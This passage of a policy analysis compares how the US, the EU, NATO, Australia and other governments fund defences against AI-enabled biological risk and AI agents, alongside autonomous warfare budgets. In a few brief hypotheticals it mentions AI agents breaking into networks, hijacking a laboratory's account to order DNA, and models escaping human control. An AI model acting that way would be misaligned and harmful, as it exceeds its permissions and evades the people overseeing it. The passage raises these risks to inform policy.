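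Most of the biotechnology provisions are meant to support industry rather than protect against misuse. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, or NSCEB (2026), welcomed the House committee's bill as a way to strengthen American biotechnology against China. Field lists a prize competition for new biotechnologies (section 227) among the bill's measures. Section 882 is more defensive, and would stop defence contractors from giving digital sequences of synthetic DNA, RNA or proteins to foreign entities of concern. A total for "biotechnology in the NDAA" would combine money for industry with money for protection against misuse.

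The 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) had not become law by early December 2026. The House passed its bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service. A week earlier, a Senate vote to begin debate on its own bill, S. 4784, had failed because it won only 50 of the 60 votes needed, with 46 against. Democrats objected to the level of defence spending and to the conflict with Iran. Staff still began merging the two bills in September. Legal 500 expects Congress to pass the act, probably after removing some partisan House provisions. Defense Daily's *Kaine* quotes Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, as expecting the NDAA and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time".

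### The $55 billion for autonomous warfare

The 2027 request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) is by far the largest American sum connected with autonomy. This Pentagon team took over Replicator, a Biden-era programme to acquire thousands of cheap drones. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) puts the request at $54.6 billion, compared with $225.9 million in 2026. The figure comes from a Pentagon document on research and development spending, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026).

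The request is more than 240 times the group's 2026 budget, but this comparison exaggerates the growth. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the 2027 figure includes "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, training and maintenance. In 2026, much of this spending was elsewhere in the defence budget. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, so the true increase is probably closer to fourfold.

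It is unclear how much of the $54.6 billion would pay for software agents, but most of it would probably go to drones and the costs of running them. At the briefing in April, Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said only that $53.6 billion was for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (moving supplies under attack), and gave no separate figure for software. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* describes the same $53.6 billion as money to expand drone production, and Legal 500 assigns it to the Drone Dominance initiative.

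"Autonomy" in the request also covers more than agentic AI. A drone that holds its position in a strong wind is autonomous in a limited sense, but it doesn't plan a task with many steps. The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator comes closer to an AI agent. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes it as software that would let one person command many different drones and boats in plain language. A commander could state the desired effect, limits and timing, and the software would divide up the work. The prize competition for it is worth up to $100 million, less than 0.2 per cent of the group's 2027 request. The competition began in January 2026, so this money may not come from the 2027 budget.

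If the orchestrator misinterpreted an order, it could send a whole fleet to the wrong place. The published figures don't show whether any of the $54.6 billion would go towards preventing or investigating such mistakes.

### Why the group may not get it

About 2 per cent of the request, $1 billion, is in the ordinary defence budget. The rest depends on a reconciliation bill that Congress has not passed. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported in early December that this route appeared to be blocked. Republicans had not agreed on the bill's size, and Democrats are due to take control of both chambers in January. Senate Republicans had approved a resolution on 10 November urging its passage before then, according to Legal 500.

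Hurst defended using reconciliation, Breaking Defense reported. He said the request was largely for one-time increases and that reconciliation would give the Pentagon longer to commit the money, which is useful when technology changes quickly. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters with him, said drones now evolve within weeks.

Congressional appropriators think annual funding is better than reconciliation. House appropriators called the administration's approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee argues that companies won't build factories for a customer whose money may disappear after a year. It adds that continuing resolutions don't extend programmes funded through reconciliation. The Pentagon had committed only half of its previous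 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it.

The appropriators have an interest in controlling spending themselves, but their argument is persuasive for drones. Extra time helps the Pentagon choose the right model, but drones also need operators, spare parts and replacements every year. A single large payment could leave the army with thousands of drones and no budget to operate and maintain them.

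Senate Republicans proposed a much smaller alternative in November. Their bill, summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, provides $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG. If that is added to the $1 billion in the ordinary request, the group's programmes would get $4 billion, about 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted but almost 18 times the group's 2026 budget. If Congress passed a continuing resolution for the whole year, the group would get roughly its 2026 budget, unless lawmakers made an exception.

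The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is also supposed to get its start-up money from the doubtful reconciliation bill, as Myers (2026) points out in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced the command on 30 September. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) says it should be running by October 2027 under a four-star officer. Until then, an interim organisation called Project Agincourt is preparing for the launch. Its leaders set deadlines in an internal memo, which Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

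The Senate's NDAA would permit such a command without requiring one. The Air and Space Forces Association, which supports those two services, fears that a separate command could slow the use of drones alongside other aircraft, according to Field. The command would be responsible for using autonomous weapons. Another body would still have to investigate an office AI agent that broke into someone else's network.

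### Money for testing models and securing agents

CAISI's budget is tiny by comparison. In fiscal year 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on it. DAWG's request for 2027 is more than 5,000 times that amount. The 2024 figure is old, but even a tenfold increase since then would leave CAISI's budget at less than 0.2 per cent of DAWG's request.

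The ratio is a poor measure of how much testing the country needs, because drones cost far more than evaluations. A country could reasonably spend a thousand times more on aircraft than on checking the software that flies them. CAISI can also call on experts in the security agencies, whose salaries come from other budgets. AISI, the British institute that does similar work, is a better comparison. Its 2025 settlement was £240 million, over 20 times CAISI's 2024 allowance at current exchange rates even before this year's increase, although the settlement probably covers several years.

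CAISI's small budget matters more because the AI Action Plan gives it so much to do. It has to test American models for several kinds of danger, examine foreign models and help other agencies write their own evaluations. If it had to test one new model every fortnight, and each test took five people a month, it would need more than ten people for that work alone. It could then hire more staff or rely more on developers' own test results.

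The United States appears to have no budget line for agent security comparable to the £40 million for Britain's National Agentic Security Unit. The NDAA provisions would require work on security standards and incident reports, which the Pentagon would pay for from broader appropriations. Security built into every agent programme may work better than a separate office that has to persuade programme managers to listen. But without a separate budget line, outsiders cannot see how much the government spends on agent security, and a manager who is over budget can cut it without Congress noticing.

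MeriTalk reports that the reconciliation request also includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. The computers could run tests of dangerous models as well as military software, but the $46 billion counts as spending on AI until the Pentagon says how it will divide their use.

Two measures from autumn 2026 concern powerful AI in general. One is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject. The accord is voluntary, and the companies, not taxpayers, would pay most of the cost. At the time of signing, no one had been named to oversee it.

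Trump then chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. The Force has no publicly known budget. Clayton can ask the intelligence agencies to lend staff, which is quick, but the agencies can ask for those staff back.

### The cuts to biodefence staff

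White House expertise on biosecurity shrank sharply in 2025. By the end of the Biden administration, about 30 people there worked on the subject, coordinating the agencies involved and giving scientific advice to senior officials. At times after Trump's return, nobody in the White House worked solely on biosecurity, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an August 2026 *Washington Post* report published in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*.

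The White House removed the whole staff of its pandemic office and revived the office only in the spring of 2026, when Ebola was spreading in Africa. The National Security Council closed its health security unit, and reorganisations broke up the biological threat teams at Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office. The White House instead relied on a changing group that included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND and two CIA employees with little experience in the field.

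These details come largely from former officials who spoke anonymously. Most had served under both Biden and Trump, so they are harder to dismiss as partisan, but former officials don't always judge their successors fairly. Paul Friedrichs, a retired general who led the pandemic office under Biden, said publicly that the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared.

The administration replied that its commitment to dealing with AI and biological risk was "clear and ongoing". It pointed to the AI Action Plan and said it was strengthening Biden's DNA screening policy, which it called inadequate and technically limited. It did not answer questions about the staffing changes. Trump had ordered that a new screening policy be issued by August 2025, but it had not appeared a year after that deadline. New rules on synthetic DNA eventually followed.

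The reply is partly fair, because a large staff can still write a weak policy. But the missed deadline suggests that the smaller staff had trouble replacing the policy it criticised. Expertise also matters in an emergency. If a hospital in Texas found an unfamiliar virus that someone might have engineered, the White House would have to decide within hours which laboratories should examine it, who should question suspects and what to tell the public. A part-time employee might know the answers but be off work that day.

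By August there were signs of renewed interest. OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, according to a person familiar with the meetings, and *Politico* reported a new initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official. At the Pentagon, a former leader of Operation Warp Speed, the programme that produced COVID-19 vaccines quickly, was helping to apply AI to new pandemic defences. Part of that work involves examining billions of small changes to antibodies to see which might protect people from new coronavirus variants.

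The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior policymakers, wants AI to receive more money. Its Apollo Program for Biodefense is a list of technologies that the group thinks could end the danger of pandemics. The commission added AI as the sixteenth priority after a meeting on 4 June 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*.

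The Commission recommends investing in disease surveillance and diagnosis, vaccines and other countermeasures, forensics, model evaluation, and DNA screening that can adapt to new designs. Model evaluation and adaptive screening most directly address the danger AI adds. The Commission cannot appropriate money, so its recommendations take effect only if Congress or the administration acts on them.

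### Whether the rhetoric and the funding diverge

The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, concluded that Trump's latest budget request did not match his administration's statements on biosecurity. In a separate analysis, it found that spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in Trump's first year, and that the administration proposed further cuts. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports both findings.

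The claim is hard to test because, according to the same report, no single federal agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity. Suppose the government transfers a $100 million network of airborne pathogen sensors from Homeland Security to the health department. Homeland Security's budget will fall and the health department's will rise, but the cities with sensors will have the same protection as before. An analyst has to track each programme as it moves between departments, and the Council complained that reorganisations had made the budget less transparent.

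A fair comparison also needs a fixed definition of biosecurity. Otherwise, an administration could make itself look generous by including ordinary public health when that spending rose and counting only protection against deliberate attacks when it fell.

The choice of years and whether the figures are adjusted for inflation can change the result too. Funding in any year looks low next to a peak, so a comparison that starts in 2024 should also show the years before it. Inflation can hide a cut. If a programme's budget stays at $100 million while prices rise by 3 per cent, it can buy about 3 per cent less.

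The comparison also has to use the same stage of the budget. The President's request shows what he wants, but Congress may reject his proposed cuts or increases. Comparing the $54.6 billion requested for DAWG with the money that biodefence agencies actually received would therefore be misleading. Comparing requests would show the administration's priorities more fairly, and comparing appropriations would show what the country was paying for.

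Whether cuts contradict the administration's rhetoric also depends on which statements count as rhetoric. The AI Action Plan mostly promises rules and tests, so the administration could cut money for vaccines without breaking any promise in it. Trump's 2025 speech to the United Nations is harder to reconcile with cuts, because he said he wanted to prevent disasters from biological weapons. He might still argue that better screening prevents more harm than the programmes he wants to end, but he would then have to show that the agencies could enforce the screening.

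The spending evidence supports a modest version of the Council's claim. Spending fell only slightly in Trump's first year, and Congress had not decided on the further cuts he proposed. The staff losses are better evidence that biosecurity had become a lower priority, because inflation or a transfer between accounts can't explain a fall from 30 specialists to, at times, none. Reversing those losses would also cost very little. At $250,000 each for salary and overheads, 30 specialists would cost $7.5 million a year, less than the Pentagon would spend on DAWG in an hour and a quarter if it received its full request and spent it evenly over the year.

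## How other governments and NATO fund them

Outside Britain and the United States, rules and strategies on AI-enabled biological harm and AI agents are easier to find than budgets for either. This section compares governments by whether they name AI-enabled biological risk, whether they name the risk from agents, who is responsible for each, and how much money comes with that responsibility. The European Union covers these points in the most detail, although its member states run the hospitals, police forces and armies that would have to deal with an attack.

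### The proposed European Biotech Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a Biotech Act on 16 December 2025, mainly to help industry. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, a law firm's guide, presents the proposal as a response to American and Chinese competition. Most of the proposal deals with clinical trials, permits and finance, but one chapter covers biodefence and the misuse of biotechnology. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) justifies that chapter partly on commercial grounds. Some member states have no rules on checking orders for dangerous synthetic DNA and others have conflicting ones, so a careful seller pays for checks that its competitors can skip.

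Under the proposal, sellers of listed products would have to find out who each customer is, where they work and what they want the product for. Warning signs include cash payment for an expensive item and delivery to a home address. Sellers would have to refuse suspicious orders, report them within 24 hours to a national contact point with links to the police, and keep sales records for three years. Universities that pass on such products would have similar duties. Benchtop machines that make DNA would need built-in screening, which would make it harder for people to avoid the checks by making the DNA themselves.

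These duties would cover the whole private market, unlike the American rules at the time the Belfer Center criticised them. Member states could fine a company up to 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But each country would run its own inspections, so a seller might face regular test purchases in one country and hardly any scrutiny in another.

A seller wouldn't have to ask for the same documents again from a customer it had checked in the previous five years, unless the new order was very different in kind or size. This would spare a cancer laboratory from proving its identity every week. But a criminal or an AI agent that took over the laboratory's account could then place an ordinary-looking order without producing any documents.

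Under the Act, an advisory group of up to 25 independent experts would monitor AI models used in biology and could raise an alert if it suspected that one posed a "biological systemic risk". If the EU's AI Act covered the model, the group would inform that Act's scientific panel, which could then alert the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If the AI Act didn't cover it, as might be true of a specialised model trained only on DNA, the group would alert the Commission and the member states directly.

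The Commission and member states would then have to take "appropriate measures", but the article doesn't list any. It also refers to the wrong paragraph for the alerts, which lawmakers can easily correct. The vague wording is a bigger problem because it leaves unclear whether officials could make a developer withdraw a dangerous model. The biologist Drew Endy was more worried about specialised models than about today's chatbots.

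The Commission proposed all this without a formal impact assessment because it considered the matter too urgent to wait. The analysis followed in May 2026. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2026), which contains that analysis, cites a joint risk assessment with member states, which found that biosecurity risks in biotechnology needed mitigation, and a report by former Finnish president Sauli Niinistö, who called for stronger defences against threats such as synthetic pathogens. Both are reasons to act, but lawmakers had to begin work on the biosecurity rules before they had an official analysis of the costs and benefits.

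The Act was still going through the legislative process in April 2026, according to *European biotech act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). Amand-Eeckhout expected the Commission to propose a second act, on industrial biotechnology, later that year. The European Parliament (2026) wants to go further on security in some respects, and has called for an EU biosecurity register and an updated action plan on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, especially bioterrorism.

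### European money for preparedness

The Biotech Act would help two kinds of biodefence project. The first, the EU Biothreat Radar, would detect new and engineered pathogens early and share their genetic data across borders. The second would build defensive capabilities, such as rapid production of diagnostic tests and tools for telling whether someone has engineered an organism. Britain has spent £1.5 million on microbial forensics, which is similar to the work on identifying engineered organisms.

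An approved project would get priority from officials and, in most cases, a decision on its permits within eight months. It would not automatically get money, but the proposal says such projects "may be given particular consideration" for EU funding if the relevant fund's rules allow it.

The most likely source of EU money for biosecurity is part of a planned European Competitiveness Fund. The European Parliament's *European Biotech Act*, an official summary, puts that part at €20.4 billion for 2028 to 2034, or about €2.9 billion a year. But the money has to cover health, biotechnology, agriculture and the wider bioeconomy, so a network of virus detectors would compete for funding with new cancer drugs and better animal feed. The figure is also still a proposal, since member states and Parliament have yet to agree on the EU's next long-term budget.

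The EU's existing programmes began before AI-enabled harm was a major concern. Its Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority, set up in 2021 after the outbreak of COVID-19, prepares supplies of vaccines and treatments, and the Commission promised €6 billion for its work from 2022 to 2027. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, has more than €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. One of its categories combines military medicine, biotechnology and protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That category could fund AI systems that recognise pathogens, but also equipment unrelated to AI, such as better gas masks.

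### The AI Office's contracts

The clearest European spending against the risks of AI itself is a much smaller contract. The AI Office sought outside help testing general-purpose models for EU-wide risks. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports that the tender was worth €9,080,000 and had six parts. Five covered specific risks: the four listed in the EU code, and "sociotechnical" risks.

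*Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the value of three of the six parts of the funding: €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, €2 million for cyber offence and €1.8 million for loss of control. That leaves about €3.5 million for the other three parts.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety organisation, won the part that includes biology. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, describes three years of work. If the full €1.8 million is available, at least six organisations would share €600,000 a year. That averages at most €100,000 each, which might pay for one scientist per organisation.

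SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop the consortium's tests for biological threats. It had already won a contract from CAISI to develop such tests for the United States. Sharing a supplier saves money and may make European and American results easier to compare. But if SecureBio's tests missed one route to a biological weapon, officials on both sides might miss it.

The closest European equivalent to the funding for Britain's National Agentic Security Unit is the EU's €1.8 million for work on loss of control. The Unit's £40 million is more than 20 times as much, but it will pay for investigating incidents after they happen, while the EU money will pay contractors to help test whether a model is likely to escape control. The EU also leaves more of the work to developers, and the Commission pays the AI Office's own staff separately.

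European officials have a legal advantage over British ones. According to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Office can evaluate general-purpose models itself, and the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. AISI has far more money, but it can test models only if developers agree. If the White House again asked American companies to keep a new model from foreign testers, AISI might be unable to test it despite having the experts to do so. The Office could still demand access if the model were sold in the EU, but it might not have enough experts to use that access well.

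### NATO's biotechnology strategy and the 1.5 per cent

NATO adopted a strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement in 2024, according to Belgium's Royal Higher Institute for Defence. Human enhancement means helping people exceed their normal abilities, for example by keeping a soldier alert without sleep. The allies want to use these technologies while "safeguarding against its malicious use by state and non-state actors", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *NATO plans to ‘leverage human enhancement technologies’*.

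NATO's announcement mostly lists ways to spend on biotechnology for defence, such as wearable health monitors for soldiers and materials that help wounds heal. The main protective use is sensors that detect biological and chemical threats. In October 2025 NATO and Belgium held the alliance's first biotechnology conference, which also focused on encouraging innovation. The strategy covers misuse, but its published aims concern biotechnology in general and don't single out the danger that AI adds.

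Member states would have to pay for most of this, because NATO's common budgets are small compared with national budgets. The main question is whether they count such spending towards the 1.5 per cent of GDP they have promised for defence-related purposes. The rules seem to allow it, since even energy and supply chain resilience are eligible, according to The Record's *NATO members aim for spending 5% of GDP on defense* (2025), although neither biosecurity nor AI security has its own heading.

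ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), from an Estonian defence research centre, points out that NATO's published figures leave out progress towards the 1.5 per cent target. NATO expects its European members and Canada to spend about $634 billion on core defence in 2026, or 2.53 per cent of their combined GDP. At the same prices, 1.5 per cent of GDP would be about $376 billion a year. That total might include both a new crane at a Dutch port and a machine that reads virus genes in a Dutch laboratory, but NATO's figures wouldn't show either.

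At the July 2026 summit in Ankara, Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, said his country spent 5.4 per cent of GDP on core defence and 1.5 per cent on related projects. His core figure is higher than NATO's estimate of 5.11 per cent, and ICDS doesn't report what the related projects were. If Estonia has reached the target nine years early, either it prepared unusually well or much of its existing spending counts towards it.

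The rules partly explain the lack of detail. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* describes annual plans showing how each ally will reach the 3.5 per cent for core defence. The core share also has an agreed definition, whereas the related share has only broad purposes. A government with a good programme against rogue agents has little reason to itemise it, because it gets the same credit for reporting one large total.

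### Australia

Australia is not a NATO member, so it has no 1.5 per cent target to meet. The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 National Defence Strategy and Integrated Investment Program*, published on 16 April 2026, allocates A$425 billion to military capability over the decade. One of its priorities is better civil preparedness for regional or global disruption, which could include a pandemic.

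The increase in funding since the 2024 strategy is much smaller than the headline figure. In a fact sheet, the Australian Department of Defence (2026) puts it at A$14 billion over four years and A$53 billion over ten. Some of that will come from selling defence property and from alternative financing, so it isn't all new money from taxpayers.

The plan includes A$12 billion to A$15 billion for autonomous and uncrewed systems. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) assigns up to A$8.1 billion of this to aircraft, A$4.5 billion to sea systems and A$2.4 billion to land systems. Australia wants to use these machines itself, like the drones in the Pentagon's $54.6 billion request, and the figure does not measure spending on protection from AI agents. The department already counts the money under its other investment priorities, so adding it to them would count it twice.

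Spending on the security of office software could be even harder to find. The Australian Government's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026) has a section on enterprise data and communications technology, where the cost of restricting an agent's permissions might well belong. An official who bought a records system with good access controls would reduce the danger from agents without labelling any of the spending as agentic security.

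Australia joined Canada and others in issuing the May 2026 technical guidance on the danger from agents. In late 2025, the government promised A$29.9 million for Australia's own AI Safety Institute. Its planned spending on autonomous systems is at least 400 times as much, although over a longer period.

The defence strategy came out two months before the breach of the Medicare website, so it can't have been a response. Any money for preventing a repeat would have to come from a later decision, and probably from a civil department rather than the defence budget, because Medicare belongs to the health and social services side of government.

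### Canada, Japan and China

Canada opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It also has a civilian agency, Health Emergency Readiness Canada, which helps prepare vaccines and treatments for emergencies. Together they could cover much of what Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab and AISI do, but neither is part of the defence budget. As a NATO member, Canada could, like the European members, count some of this spending towards the 1.5 per cent.

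Japan puts some similar work under a third heading, economic security, which covers a country's supplies, infrastructure and important technologies. Its K Program has ¥500 billion for research in fields that include biotechnology, cyberspace, space and the oceans. Most of the money goes to technology that Japan wants to have. Projects to detect pathogens and projects to make biological manufacturing cheaper could both qualify, so the total doesn't measure biosecurity spending. Japan has also had an AI Safety Institute since February 2024, inside a public agency for information technology.

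China lists biology and AI as separate national security concerns. Its May 2025 white paper on national security covers both, and the Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan include them among emerging areas where the state should strengthen security. That list also includes data, the deep sea and the polar regions, so China uses the word "security" more broadly than Britain does.

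China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in September 2025, connects biosecurity and agentic AI more directly. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of biological and other weapons, and that AI systems could escape human control. The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, raises two similar concerns. But the framework is guidance and has no budget of its own, so the government would need separate laws to punish companies that ignore it and separate funding to test whether they comply.

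### Why comparable figures are scarce

These sums are hard to compare partly because they cover different periods. Canada's C$50 million covers five years, Australia's defence plan covers ten and the EU's proposed long-term budget covers seven, so a fair comparison requires yearly amounts. The year whose prices a government uses can also matter. NATO says its European members and Canada increased defence spending in 2025 by over $90 billion at 2021 prices, or close to $139 billion at 2025 prices. Comparing the first figure with another country's current budget would understate the increase by about a third.

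The sums also come from different stages of the funding process. The AI Office's €1.8 million is the value of an awarded contract. The €20.4 billion for the EU's health and biotechnology programmes is proposed funding that won't start until 2028, and NATO's 1.5 per cent is a pledge for 2035.

A deeper problem is that government budgets leave out what companies spend to comply with regulation. If the EU made 100 DNA companies each spend €200,000 a year on checking customers, and another government spent €20 million a year on a public screening service, the protection might be equally good and the total cost the same. But only the second government's budget would include the €20 million. The EU proposal would also cost member states money, because they would have to run contact points, inspect sellers and train customs officers. That money would probably come from their police and health budgets,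 recorded in 27 different sets of accounts.

A government may also protect people well without using the new names. A laboratory in Tokyo that identifies unknown viruses is useful whether or not its funding is labeled as AI funding. The opposite can also happen, as with Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. Comparing governments by label would therefore favor those that use the new names, even if they don't protect people better.

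### The four answers compared

In the table, "not assessed" means that the question remains open, not that the government has no policy or money. The entries for Canada, Japan and China rely mostly on documents from 2024 and 2025, so their 2026 budgets may contain more.

| Government | AI-enabled biological risk named | Agentic risk named | Who is responsible | Money attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
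| European Union | Yes, in the proposed Biotech Act | Yes, as loss of control | Commission and national inspectors for biology, AI Office for general-purpose models | €1.8m for tests that include biology, €1.8m for loss of control; no fixed sum for biodefence projects |
| NATO | Misuse of biotechnology in general | Not in the spending categories | Mainly member states | No separate figure within the 1.5% of GDP |
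| Australia | Not assessed | Yes, in joint technical guidance | AI Safety Institute for testing, cyber agency for guidance | A$29.9m for the institute; nothing separate for agents in the headline defence figures |
| Canada | Not assessed | Yes, in joint technical guidance | AI Safety Institute for testing, cyber agency for guidance | C$50m over five years for the institute |
| Japan | Not assessed | Not assessed | AI Safety Institute for AI; others not assessed | ¥500bn for many technologies; no separate figure for either risk |
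| China | Yes, in the AI framework | Yes, as loss of human control | Cyberspace regulator for the AI framework; others not assessed | Not assessed |

The EU comes closest to treating both biosecurity and agentic AI as full risk categories, because the AI Office's code lists the risks and its contracts add a little public money. The EU's biodefence rules are more detailed than anything in the British Budget, but they are still a proposal. Britain announced money for an agentic AI unit before settling which incidents companies must report, which is roughly the reverse of the EU's order.

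Other governments most often address AI risks by funding a small testing institute. The same staff can cover both biology and AI agents, which suits a country with few specialists. But the institute's budget doesn't show whether anyone is ready to inspect DNA companies or respond to incidents. The large sums in the table go to broad programmes that mostly support the use of new technologies.

Secrecy probably explains some of the gaps. Working out which groups want biological weapons is naturally a job for intelligence agencies, and few governments publish how many analysts they assign to it. China's defence budget is also much less detailed than the American one, so the lack of a budget line for an activity is weak evidence that China isn't doing it.

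For NATO and Australia, budget headings explain why the spending is hard to find better than secrecy does. Estonia's related spending isn't secret in principle, since its parliament votes on the budgets involved, but finding the biosecurity spending would mean going through civil accounts project by project. Secrecy is also unlikely to explain why there is no public body to investigate incidents involving civilian AI agents. A government that had created one would have good reason to publicise it, because companies can't report incidents to an office they don't know exists.
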